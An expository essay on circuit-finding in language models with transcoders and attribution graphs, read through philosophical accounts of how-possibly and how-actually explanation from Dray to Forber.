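# How-Possibly and How-Actually Explanations of Neural Network Circuits

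## Circuits and the replacement models used to find them

A circuit is an account of which internal parts of a trained artificial neural network produce some piece of its behaviour, and how each part affects the next. Finding circuits is a main aim of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside such networks. Researchers find many recent circuits by training a second, more readable network, called a replacement model, to reproduce the internal signals of the first, and then tracing the circuit in the replacement. A circuit found this way shows how the behaviour could come about, but the original network may produce it by different steps. Philosophers of science call an account of how something could come about a how-possibly explanation, and an account of how it does come about a how-actually explanation. They were studying this distinction long before research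 on circuits began.

### Weights, activations and layers

A neural network turns one list of numbers (an encoded sentence, say) into another through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple functions. The multipliers are the network's weights. Training adjusts them gradually until the outputs fit a large body of examples, and after that they stay the same for every input. The intermediate results, called activations, change from input to input. Anyone with access to the network can print out every weight and activation, but it is hard to turn those numbers into a description that a person can follow.

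The networks at issue here are mostly language models of the transformer type, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score (a logit) for every token that might come next. For each token position it keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from one token position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the information at a single position. Both add their results to the stream:

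$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, stress how useful this addition is: the state at any layer is a sum of contributions, so one can ask how much each component put in.

An MLP consists of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to it. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neuron then adds to the MLP's output in proportion to the result.

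### Features and circuits

In early work on image networks, some neurons seemed to respond to one recognisable thing, but most neurons in language models fire on several unrelated concepts, a property researchers call polysemanticity. Although neurons look like the natural parts to name in an explanation, a diagram built from polysemantic neurons explains little because nobody can label its parts.

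The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain the geometry in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. A space has room for only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. If a network represents each concept as a direction and has more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap, and a reading along one picks up a little of the others it overlaps. When each concept is rare, few are present at once, so there is little interference. Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models, though. Shi and colleagues note that neurons can be polysemantic without it. Two concepts may lie along perpendicular directions that run diagonally to the neurons, and then each neuron responds to both.

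Researchers therefore look for better units than neurons. A feature is a pattern or direction in a network's activations that researchers take to stand for something, such as "Texas" or "the end of a plural noun". In the work described below, "feature" can also mean a unit of the replacement model. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation predict the presence of the concept and that the feature have a causal effect on the network's behaviour. A feature can meet the first requirement but not the second because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the network may not use a feature that fits a verbal description very well.

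Testing for a causal difference requires an intervention, a deliberate change to an internal state. The researcher removes, replaces or strengthens a feature while the network runs and observes the effect. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) introduce *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that supports such interventions. The user specifies a layer, a token position, a feature and its new value, and the library returns the altered scores for the next token.

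Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's full computational graph. Its nodes are components or features, its edges represent the flow of information between them, and together they contribute to some behaviour. Some circuits cover a whole task, defined by a dataset of examples, and others cover a single prompt. A proposed circuit is a candidate circuit until there is enough evidence to confirm or reject it.

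### How a transcoder is trained

The replacement models consist largely of transcoders. A transcoder does the job of an MLP but has many more units, very few of which are active at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) developed the method from an idea that earlier work had proposed but not explored.

To train one, researchers run the original network on a large amount of text and record what goes into the MLP at a given layer ($x$) and what comes out. The transcoder receives the same input and computes

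$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. A feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly a given input activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output in proportion to that activation. Hanna and colleagues put the usual number of features at 32 times the width of the input or more. Training then changes the $W$s and $b$s so as to lower the loss

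$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - TC(x)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The left-hand term grows as the transcoder's output gets further from the MLP's. The right-hand term grows with the total activation of the features, so it pushes most of them to zero on any one input. $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Training does not change the original network's weights. The loss does not depend on how the MLP computes its output.

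The features have no labels when training ends. To label one, researchers look at the texts that activate it most and at the tokens it makes more or less likely. For one feature in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, Dunefsky and colleagues worked out which tokens would activate it most directly. These included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests the label "Polish surnames". In a blind test on 50 random features from another small model, they found a clear pattern in 41, a possible one in 8 and none in 1. Labels can also be wrong. In *Circuit Tracing*, the main methods paper for what follows, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report that they mislabeled a feature as "a sum ending in 5" when it represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9".

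Ameisen and colleagues, who work mostly at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, use a variant with a longer reach. In a cross-layer transcoder a feature takes its input at one layer and adds to the MLP outputs of that layer and of every later one. The reconstruction at layer $\ell$ is therefore a sum over all layers up to it:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

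with $a^{\ell'}$ the activations of the features at layer $\ell'$. The gain is in readability. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven "Copenhagen" features in a row, each activating the next. The cross-layer version put them all into features at the first layer.

### The replacement model and its local version

A replacement model is the original network with the transcoder's reconstruction in place of every MLP and the attention parts unchanged. It predicts the next token like any language model, but its errors accumulate. A small error at one layer becomes part of the input to the next, where the transcoder receives activations unlike those it was trained on.

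Barez and colleagues report that the replacement model agrees with the original on the most likely next token for only about 50% of prompts. The figure comes from Ameisen and colleagues, who measured it for their largest transcoder, with 10 million features, on a small 18-layer research model. They kept only cases that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, in order to leave out "boring" tokens, so the rate on ordinary running text would be different. The figure does not describe Claude 3.5 Haiku, the October 2024 production model in which Anthropic found its best-known circuits. It may not carry over to that model, because the reconstructions there were rougher, with a normalised error of 21.7% against about 11.5% for the research model.

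A stand-in that gives a different answer half the time is an awkward thing to trace circuits in. So for each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model, which they patch until it agrees with the original on that prompt:

1. They run the original network on the prompt and record its attention patterns (how strongly each position draws on each other position) and the divisors that it uses to keep the residual stream at a workable scale.
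2. They run the replacement model with these recorded values frozen in place, so that it never computes its own.
3. At every layer and token position they subtract the transcoder's output from the MLP's true output and add the difference back as a constant, the error term.

If a number in the MLP's output is 10 and the transcoder gives 8, the error term is 2. With all the error terms added, every activation and output score matches the original model's exactly.

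The local replacement model matches the original on its prompt by construction, because the error terms make up any difference. A transcoder with random weights would match too, with enormous error terms, so the match is no evidence that the features are any good. The match also holds for only one prompt, since a new prompt brings new attention patterns and new errors. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to an approximation of a curve near a single point, which becomes less accurate farther away. They state that the local model may use different mechanisms from the original, and they call the extent to which the two respond alike to disturbances "mechanistic faithfulness".

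### From local replacement model to attribution graph

Freezing the attention patterns and divisors also makes it possible to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of what contributed to what on one prompt. With those parts fixed and the MLPs' nonlinear steps contained inside the features, the direct effect of one feature on the input to another can be calculated by multiplication.

The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, for the active features at each position, for the error terms and for the likeliest output tokens. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the value

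$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much one unit of that activation adds to the target's input along all direct routes, including those through the frozen attention. In the simplest case, with ordinary transcoders and a single token position, $w_{s \to t}$ is the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector. As an invented example, if a "Dallas" feature has activation 4 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, the edge between them is 2. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, before the threshold that decides whether it fires. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes these values as exact, conditional on the frozen quantities.

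Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, so researchers next prune the graph. Ameisen and colleagues rescale the edges into each node so that their sizes sum to one, multiply the values along every path from a node to the output, and add up the results. They keep the nodes with the largest totals. By default, this leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then sort the remaining nodes by hand into groups with related meanings, called supernodes, which can take one to two hours per graph.

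The graph omits parts of the computation. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one stops there. The graph also does not explain why attention went where it did. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and then breaks off at a second "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but does not show the more interesting step, how the model picked out that word. In the companion paper of case studies, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

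### The Dallas graph

That companion paper opens with an example that has become standard. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. A language model might instead have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in its training data.

Lindsey and colleagues computed the attribution graph with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million features, then grouped features they judged to belong together into supernodes. In their simplified diagram, "Dallas" promotes "Texas", and "Texas" promotes "say Austin", a group of features that raise the score of the token "Austin". A second path runs from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin". The diagram therefore contains the two steps a person would take, but it also contains shortcuts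 that contribute to the answer without going through "Texas". Because "Texas" is a supernode, "the Texas feature" is shorthand for a group of features.

The same pattern appears in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) traced nearly the same prompt in that model and used another language model to group the features. They tested 100 questions of this form, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country, and their procedure found a group for the middle step in 97. In two of the other three cases, the features were present but the procedure missed them. The Texas step is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of one transcoder or one team's interpretation. But the Gemma graphs also come from transcoders, so they share any distortions the method introduces, and Patel and colleagues treat circuit tracing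 as a way of generating hypotheses.

Lindsey and colleagues take the same view of their own graph. They write that it establishes that the *replacement model* goes from Dallas to Austin in several steps, but that it is a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they then tested by intervening on the original network. This difference is easy to overlook because the graph reaches the right answer by a sensible route. But the error terms guarantee the answer, and the route runs through units that Claude 3.5 Haiku does not contain, so the claim that the original network works as the graph shows needs further justification.

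## What a how-possibly explanation is

Until someone tests it on the original network, the Dallas graph is what philosophers would call a how-possibly explanation. Some philosophers reserve the term for answers to a special kind of question, while others apply it to any explanation that still lacks evidence. Evidence can turn a how-possibly explanation into a how-actually one only on the second usage, because on the first the two kinds answer different questions.

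Two circuit cases help to tell the definitions apart. The first is the Dallas graph as it stood before Lindsey and colleagues intervened on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The second is their explanation of how the same model, which produces one token at a time, could plan a rhyme and write a couplet whose second line leads smoothly to it. They proposed, and then tested by experiment, that after a line ending in "grab it", features for candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" become active before the second line begins and influence the words leading up to the rhyme. The philosophers below were not writing about neural networks, so what their definitions imply for these two cases is an inference.

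### Dray and the twenty-foot catch

The term goes back to "Explaining Why and Explaining How", a chapter of William Dray's *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957). Dray was arguing against the covering-law model, according to which explaining an event means showing that it was to be expected, given general laws and earlier circumstances. He found a counterexample on the back cover of a magazine. A radio announcer described a long fly ball heading for a spot high on the centre-field fence, then reported that the fielder had caught it. Listeners who knew the fence was twenty feet high could not understand how, but spectators had seen the fielder run up the ladder of the scorekeeper's platform at the back of centre field.

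The listeners believe that the fielder caught the ball, because the announcer is reliable, but they also believe that nobody can jump twenty feet. The platform explains the catch by removing the conflict between these beliefs. Learning the fielder's motives, or that fielders usually catch long fly balls, would not remove it. Dray distinguishes this how-possibly explanation, which rebuts the presumption that something could not have happened, from an explanation of why it happened, which rebuts the presumption that it need not have happened by showing that it had to. He calls the two logically independent, since they answer different questions. Someone who has heard about the ladder has the whole how-possibly explanation, even without knowing why the fielder went to the trouble.

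How-possibly explanations don't depend on human choice. Dray also imagines a holidaymaker who hears that an avalanche has destroyed his usual resort and protests that those hills never get enough snow for a decent day's skiing. Explaining that the winter was more severe than any before it removes his objection.

In these examples the explanation consists of facts. There was a ladder, and the fielder climbed it. In a 1968 reply to critics, Dray said explicitly that a how-possibly explanation has to cite a condition that was necessary for the event and that really held (discussed in Verreault-Julien's 2019 philosophy of economics thesis, *Understanding With Models*). If the condition is false or irrelevant, the result is only a "possible explanation how-possibly". For Dray, then, "possibly" means that the event was possible after all, not that the explanation is in doubt.

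The rhyme puzzle has the same structure as the catch. The presumption is that a network that outputs one word at a time cannot be preparing a word that comes much later. This presumption fails because the one-word limit applies only to the output. The activations at the end of the first line can carry information about a later word, and attention can pass that information to later positions. This is true of transformers in general, so it answers Dray's question before anyone has traced a circuit.

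On Dray's definition, a how-possibly explanation rebuts a presumption that the thing to be explained could not happen. The fresh Dallas graph does not meet this definition, because nobody supposed that a language model could not answer "Austin". Someone might have doubted that the model could get to "Austin" in two steps, but that doubt is about how the model gets the answer, and Dray's definition concerns doubts about whether it could give the answer.

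### Hempel's reply

Carl Hempel, the main defender of the covering-law model, saw no need for a second kind of explanation. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (1965), he argues that people ask how something could possibly have happened when one of their beliefs seems to rule it out, and that the answer that will satisfy them depends on which belief that is. He therefore places Dray's distinction in the pragmatics of explanation, which concerns the people who ask and answer, and leaves the logic of explanation unchanged.

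Hempel gives the example of a friend who reports that his teaspoon melted in a cup of hot punch. This is puzzling because metals generally do not melt at that temperature, and it may be enough to answer that some, such as Wood's alloy, do. A full explanation would include this answer and also establish that the spoon was made of Wood's alloy, for practical jokers. Hempel cites Passmore, a reviewer of Dray's book, who held that anyone who answers a how-possibly question with more than a guess is sketching a why-necessarily explanation. Hempel calls this view basically sound, provided that it also covers explanations that make the event only probable.

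One of Hempel's own examples fits Dray's view better, though. A man who believes that spilling salt always brings bad luck within three days spills some, has no bad luck, and asks how that could be. We can tell him little more than that his generalisation is false. Hempel grants that no why-necessarily explanation of the man's good fortune is available, so the answer cannot be a sketch of one.

Salmon, in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, a history of the debate, raises two further objections. An airliner had crashed on take-off from Denver in a snowstorm and flipped onto its back. News reports mentioned two possible causes. The plane might have met turbulence from another aircraft's wing tips, or the ground crew might have de-iced one wing more often than the other, leaving ice that reduced the lift on one side. Salmon counts both as satisfactory answers to the how-possibly question, although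 the cause was still unknown when he wrote. He holds that any potential explanation will do if known facts do not rule it out. In Hempel's vocabulary, a potential explanation has the form of an explanation, but its premises may be false. Salmon's other objection is that, to explain how an improbable event could happen, it is enough to show that its probability is above zero. His example is a crash at Detroit in which the pilot had apparently failed to extend the wing flaps, the co-pilot had not noticed, and the warning signal had either failed or gone unheeded.

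The term has changed meaning here, since Dray's ladder was really there but the ice on the wing may not have been. *Three conceptions of explaining how possibly* treats these as separate varieties. One shows that a person's earlier beliefs did not exclude the event, and the other offers a potential account of how it came about, usually with more such accounts to follow. Verreault-Julien complains that much of the recent literature uses Dray's language for Hempel's concept.

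The newly drawn Dallas graph counts as a how-possibly explanation by Salmon's standard. So does the rival explanation that the model had memorised the ending, since the facts known at that stage rule out neither. The form of the graph also fits Hempel's notion of a potential explanation rather well. The score for "Austin" follows from the unpruned graph by arithmetic, but the premises may not hold for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the rhyme case, the general remark about activations and attention works like the remark about Wood's alloy, in that it removes the surprise without explaining what this network did with this couplet.

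### Brandon and Resnik: an explanation short of evidence

In the philosophy of biology the potential-explanation sense became the usual one, largely through Robert Brandon's 1990 book *Adaptation and Environment*. Pearson (2018), in *How-Possibly Explanation in Biology*, sets out Brandon's reasoning. Brandon asked what it would take to explain a trait completely as an adaptation, and he listed five kinds of evidence:

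- evidence that natural selection acted on the trait;
- an ecological explanation of that selection;
- the genetics of the trait, or at least evidence that it is heritable;
- information about the structure of the population, including the flow of genes within it;
- information from the family tree about which form of the trait came first.

An account that has only some of these explains how the trait possibly arose, and the same account explains how it actually arose once it has all five. The difference is one of degree, and an explanation can change from one kind to the other without any change in its content.

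Resnik (1991), in *How-possibly explanations in biology*, agrees that enough empirical support can turn a how-possibly explanation into a how-actually one. He adds that how-possibly explanations are useful before then because they help biologists develop theories and suggest new areas of research. Carl Craver uses the term similarly, for loosely constrained conjectures about mechanisms. Alisa Bokulich objects that the level of abstraction matters as well as the evidence.

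Pearson notices an ambiguity in this view. An explanation can be incomplete because there is little evidence for it, or because it leaves out some of the factors that produced the outcome. Brandon is concerned with evidence, but most of Resnik's examples are explanations that leave out factors.

The fresh Dallas graph fits this definition much better than it fits Dray's. It lacks evidence, because nobody has yet intervened on the original network, and it lacks factors, because it leaves its error nodes and attention patterns unexplained. Interventions can supply the evidence without supplying the missing factors, so someone who calls a graph a how-actually explanation ought to say whether they mean that it is well supported or that it is complete. Brandon's list doesn't directly help, because it is specific to natural selection. A list for circuits would need different questions, such as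 whether the features correspond to anything in the original network and whether changing them has the effects that the circuit predicts.

In the rhyme case, the network may choose its rhyme early and write towards it, or it may improvise and look for a rhyming word only when it reaches the end of the line. Before any experiment, both accounts are how-possibly explanations in Brandon's sense. The planning account is also useful in the way Resnik has in mind, since researchers can use it to decide where to look. If the network plans, some trace of the rhyme word should be present at the end of the first line. On this view, the general fact about transformers, which fully answered Dray's question, is barely the beginning of an explanation.

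### Pearson: some how-possibly explanations are complete

Pearson accepts that many how-possibly explanations are unfinished in the way Brandon describes, but he argues that others are complete, depending on the context. In what he calls the sufficiency context, people want a list of the factors that produced something, with evidence for each. In the strategy context, they want to know whether a general approach can explain the thing at all. They begin in disbelief, and the explanation is complete once an earnest listener ought to give up that disbelief. Patrick Forber had already defended complete how-possibly explanations, but Pearson thinks he restricted them too narrowly, to certain formal models of evolution.

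Pearson's case study is Wilhelm His, a nineteenth-century embryologist who thought that mechanical forces shape the embryo. He slit a fairly elastic rubber tube along part of its length and bent it. The slit opened into the same spindle shape as an embryo's neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. He also imitated the frontmost fold of the developing brain by pulling back the open end of a tube with a thread.

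His's tube models would be hopeless as a list of the causes of development, because the force came from His's hands, as Pearson points out, and no hands shape an embryo. But His published them in 1874, the same year his opponent Ernst Haeckel wrote that mechanical principles "are of no value" in explaining embryos. Haeckel taught that an embryo passes through the forms of its ancestors. Pearson reads the models as a complete reply to Haeckel's disbelief.

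Pearson says the rubber tubes demonstrate that mechanical factors make a difference to animal development, which is more than they can show. They show only that mechanical factors affect the shape of rubber and that the resulting shapes resemble those of embryos. This is enough to answer someone who says that mechanics could not produce such shapes. But under Pearson's own definition, the strategy must really make a difference to the thing explained, and establishing that requires looking at embryos.

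A local replacement model is much like His's tube. It gets from "Dallas" to "Austin" in a different material and with outside help from the frozen attention patterns and the error terms. It is a fair reply to a sceptic who denies that any chain of readable features could do this, though the reply is weaker the more the result depends on the error terms. It is an incomplete list of what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. Disbelief is easier to imagine in the case of the rhyme, since many people would expect a next-word predictor only to improvise. Answering them requires a network that demonstrably plans ahead, and a small one trained for the purpose would serve as well as Claude.

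### Verreault-Julien: possibly (p because q)

Dray, Hempel, Brandon and their successors all talk about what could or might be so. Verreault-Julien makes this the defining feature. Let $p$ be the explanandum, which is what someone wants to explain, and $q$ the explanans, which does the explaining. A how-actually explanation then has the form

$$p \text{ because } q$$

and a how-possibly explanation has the form

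$$\Diamond\,(p \text{ because } q)$$

The diamond means "it is possible that". "Because" stands for whatever relation a given theory of explanation requires. For circuits, the natural reading is causal.

The diamond precedes the whole clause because any part of the clause may be in doubt. Verreault-Julien's main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model of residential segregation. In the model, households try to satisfy a small preference for neighbours like themselves, and the city becomes segregated. People already knew that segregation happens, but doubted whether anything milder than strong discriminatory preferences could cause it. In other cases, $p$ and $q$ are both established facts, and the open question is whether one explains the other. Verreault-Julien writes Dray's version as "$\Diamond p$ because $c$", where $c$ is a condition that really held. This version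 can't express either kind of doubt because the diamond applies only to $p$.

The Dallas case needs the wider form because $p$ and $q$ could both be true while "$p$ because $q$" is false. Claude 3.5 Haiku does answer "Austin" ($p$). Suppose researchers also establish that its activations represent Texas while it produces the answer ($q$). The model could still be answering from memory, with the Texas representation having no effect on the answer.

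A possibility claim can also be false. For "possibly ($p$ because $q$)" to be true, $p$ and $q$ must each be possible, in the same sense of "possible". For example, Verreault-Julien regards the young-earth creationist claim that a flood produced the Grand Canyon as causally impossible, and so not even a possible causal explanation. But nothing inside the parentheses has to be actual. "$p$ because $q$" implies "possibly ($p$ because $q$)", but the converse does not hold. One can know that an explanation is possible without any evidence that it is the actual one, or even with good evidence for a different one.

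Verreault-Julien leaves users to state which kind of possibility they mean. He also admits that he has no general criterion for telling a genuine possibility from a just-so story, such as Kipling's tale of how the camel got its hump. This is a serious gap for circuits, because the graph of a transcoder with random weights would also end in "Austin", and the formula gives no way to decide whether that graph describes a possibility.

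On this account, an explanation is a set of statements, whereas a model is usually a physical object or a piece of mathematics, so a model is not itself an explanation of either kind. But what is true in a model can give someone a reason to believe a statement about the world, which is why Verreault-Julien says that models supply evidence for how-possibly explanations. He uses the same distinction to answer van Riel, who argues that many models cannot describe possibilities because they contain idealisations that could not be true of anything. Verreault-Julien replies that the possibility operator (◇) applies to the statement about the world, which need not repeat the idealisations. How strongly a model supports such a statement depends on how the model relates to its target, and he takes no position on that.

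Applied to the freshly drawn Dallas graph, this separates three statements:

1. In the local replacement model, the answer is "Austin" because of the "Texas" features.
2. Possibly, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the answer is "Austin" because of the "Texas" features.
3. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the answer is "Austin" because of the "Texas" features.

We can establish the statement about the replacement model by calculation. The result is evidence for the possibility claim, and weaker evidence for the claim about what Claude 3.5 Haiku actually does. Applying it to Claude 3.5 Haiku requires some translation, because "the Texas features" must then refer to something that network could contain, such as a direction in its activations.

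Verreault-Julien departs from Dray in two ways. First, he does not require a how-possibly explanation to give a necessary condition, since a sufficient one may show just as well that something is possible. This fits the rhyming case, where early planning is not necessary because a network could also find a rhyme by improvising. Second, he denies that how-possibly questions need their own kind of answer. If Claude 3.5 Haiku does plan its rhymes using "rabbit" features, then it could do so, and a how-actually explanation also answers the how-possibly question.

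### Brainard: showing that and explaining how

A proof that something is possible can leave people as puzzled as before. In *How to Explain How-Possibly*, Brainard requires any definition of a how-possibly explanation to distinguish it from such a proof. Under her own definition, a how-possibly explanation must be a potential explanation of why the thing is actually the case, and it must relieve what she calls an imaginative frustration in the person who receives it. That person can then imagine how the thing could come about, beyond just knowing that it is possible.

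A case that Salmon discusses for another purpose shows the difference. A cat dropped upside down from a sufficient height, without any spin, lands on its feet. This looks impossible, because angular momentum is conserved and the cat began with none. Experiments show that it happens, which proves that it is possible but doesn't explain how. It stops looking impossible when one learns that a cat can twist its body in various ways while its net angular momentum stays at zero.

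In the rhyme example, suppose someone trained a simple classifier to predict the coming rhyme word from the network's activations at the end of the first line, and it worked. That would show that the network can represent the word early, but it would not help anyone imagine how that representation could shape the six or seven words before the rhyme. A circuit in which "rabbit" features raise the scores of words that lead towards "rabbit" does help with this, so unlike the classifier, it meets Brainard's second condition.

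Her definition also makes the labelling of graphs unexpectedly important. A raw attribution graph with millions of edges may be a good potential explanation, but it relieves nobody's frustration, whereas the pruned diagram with its named supernodes can. A wrong label relieves frustration just as well as a right one. The label "a sum ending in 5", for example, was easy to imagine but mistaken. The feeling of seeing how something works is therefore no evidence that it works that way. Most people would have had no frustration for the Dallas diagram to relieve, since they would take the same two steps themselves.

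### What a test does to each kind

Suppose researchers now intervene on the original network at the points specified in a circuit. The output may or may not change as predicted. In either case, whether the circuit still counts as a how-possibly explanation depends on the definition of that term.

| Account | The test succeeds | The test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Dray | The explanation has its facts right. Why the behaviour had to occur is still a separate question. | The cited fact is false, and the behaviour looks impossible again unless some other fact removes the obstacle. |
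| Hempel | A potential explanation gains support as a true one. | It is a potential explanation with a false premise. |
| Brandon and Resnik | The explanation moves towards how-actually. | It loses support, and researchers look for another. |
| Pearson, strategy context | If the audience already accepts the strategy, there is nothing left to complete. | The strategy may survive, since only one way of carrying it out has failed. |
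| Verreault-Julien | "$p$ because $q$" gains support, and "possibly ($p$ because $q$)" remains true. | "$p$ because $q$" loses support. The possibility claim may or may not survive. |
| Brainard | The explanation gains support, but the recipient can imagine no more than before. | The recipient can still imagine how it could happen, though it probably does not happen that way. |

For Brandon and Resnik, evidence can turn a how-possibly explanation into a how-actually one, and Hempel's potential explanations can be upgraded in the same way. For Dray, and for Pearson in the strategy context, a successful test cannot do this because the two kinds of explanation answer different questions. Verreault-Julien's view falls in between. The same evidence can bear on both the how-possibly and the how-actually claim, but a researcher who moves from the first to the second is asserting something new and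 stronger.

For attribution graphs, the practical choice is between Brandon's usage and Verreault-Julien's, which differ most when a test fails. Suppose that suppressing the Texas representation in Claude 3.5 Haiku had not affected the answer "Austin", and that researchers had ruled out every technical fault. A reader following Brandon would drop the explanation, while one following Verreault-Julien would first have to ask what "possibly" meant. If it meant that nothing known excludes the Texas route, the test has made the claim false. If it meant that a network of this kind can take such a route, the claim may still be true.

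## Kinds of possibility and which rival circuits count

The two meanings of "possible" for the Texas route also matter when researchers decide what to test. A test supports an explanation over particular alternatives, so researchers need a way to decide which alternatives to include. Patrick Forber, a philosopher of biology, examined the connection between possibility and testing in a 2010 paper on evolution.

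### Forber's genuine rivals

An observation that fits several explanations equally well supports none of them over the others. Giraffes use their long necks to reach high leaves, and males also use theirs to fight each other, so watching giraffes feed doesn't show which use made long necks spread. Forber holds that confirmation depends on which hypotheses biologists consider genuine rivals. A genuine rival is consistent with the known constraints on the case, and explaining how something is possible helps establish what those constraints are.

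Global constraints apply to evolving populations in general, while local constraints come from facts about one population. Pearson describes a kind of how-possibly explanation for each. A global how-possibly explanation is a formal model with an abstract variable in place of any real population. It shows that an outcome, such as the frequency of an allele (a variant of a gene), can follow from the model's parameters. In Forber's words, the outcome need only be "consistent with a specific set of information". A local how-possibly explanation concerns a particular population with its actual features, such as its size.

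Population size can determine whether chance is a serious rival to natural selection. Suppose a new allele spread to every member of a population within 5,000 generations. Selection could have spread it, and so could genetic drift, the random change in allele frequencies from one generation to the next. Formal models show that drift can do this and how long it takes. If an allele with no effect on survival spreads to the whole population, it takes about $4N$ generations on average, where $N$ is the number of breeding adults. With 1,000 adults that is 4,000 generations, so drift is a serious rival and the speed of the spread is little evidence for selection. With a million adults it is 4 million generations, so drift is a very unlikely explanation and the same observation supports selection.

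This reasoning can go wrong if the list of rivals is incomplete. An allele can also spread because it sits next to a favoured one on the same chromosome, and a biologist who had never thought of this would wrongly conclude that the allele itself was useful. *The Nature and Limits of Eliminative Reasoning* (2026) calls this worry familiar and adds that alternatives nobody could have foreseen have defeated influential arguments of this type.

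Another difficulty is that statistical evidence seldom contradicts a hypothesis outright. For example, drift in the large population is extremely improbable but not impossible. In *Reconceiving Eliminative Inference* (2011), Forber argues that strict deductive elimination still has a role in science, alongside evidence that only makes hypotheses more or less probable.

### Objective and epistemic possibility

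*How-possibly explanations in economics: anything goes?* distinguishes objective from epistemic how-possibly explanations. A possibility is objective if the world allows it, and epistemic if a given body of knowledge does not rule it out. For all Isaac Newton knew, some chemical reaction could turn lead into gold, so this was an epistemic possibility for him. It was not an objective possibility, because chemical reactions do not change one element into another.

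A mechanism can also be possible even though we know it isn't the actual one. Biologists know that human genes consist of DNA, which rules out any other molecule as the explanation of human heredity, but a different molecule may be able to do the same job. Koskinen (2017), in *Synthetic biology and the search for alternative genetic systems*, discusses the work of Steven Benner's group, which builds chemical systems that differ in structure from DNA to test whether they can carry genetic information. Koskinen argues that how-possibly models like these are worth studying even when biologists already have a how-actually model, because biologists can still ask why nature uses this design and not another.

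Verreault-Julien's diamond can stand for either kind of possibility. Both kinds bear on whether a circuit is a genuine rival, since a circuit remains a rival as long as nothing known excludes it, and much of the knowledge that excludes rivals is about what the world allows. Norton sets a stricter standard in *How to Make Possibility Safe for Empiricists*. Apart from logical possibility, he counts as possible only what the evidence positively allows. By that standard, a circuit would not become possible just because nobody had found an objection to it.

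### From some network to these weights

Forber was writing about organisms, but his distinction carries over to circuits fairly naturally. Given a behaviour and a candidate circuit, one can make four claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. Some neural network could produce the behaviour this way.
2. A network with this architecture, meaning these kinds of parts in these numbers and sizes, could do so.
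3. The training that this network had could result in a network that does so.
4. This network, with its actual weights, does so.

If $P_1$ to $P_4$ are the sets of circuits for which each claim is true, then

$$P_4 \subseteq P_3 \subseteq P_2 \subseteq P_1$$

The limits of an architecture are global in Forber's sense, because they apply to every network of that design, while the training data and the weights are local. The architecture's limits rule out some circuits in the trained network, but a circuit within those limits may still be absent from it. The graph of a transcoder with random weights doesn't even show that the architecture can run a circuit, because it contains hardly any steps that a network could take.

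The broadest evidence comes from the universal approximation theorems, which mathematicians began to prove in the late 1980s. Let $f$ be any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and let $\varepsilon$ be any margin of error above zero. Then there is a network $g$ with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) such that

$$|f(x) - g(x)| < \varepsilon$$

for every input $x$ in the range. The theorems set no limit on the number of neurons, so they do not show that a network of a given size can do the job. They are also about outputs only. They establish that some network could have the behaviour, but not that it could produce the behaviour by any particular steps.

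Researchers can show that an architecture can follow particular steps by building a network that does. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues wrote Tracr, a compiler for programs in RASP, a small language whose operations match what the parts of a transformer can do. Tracr works out weights that make a transformer run a given program. If the compiled network is no larger than the network being explained, this proves that the explained network's architecture could run that algorithm. A failed attempt proves much less, because the builder may have overlooked a way to do it. Failures can still be informative, and Koskinen argues that in synthetic biology they help to narrow the range of possible designs.

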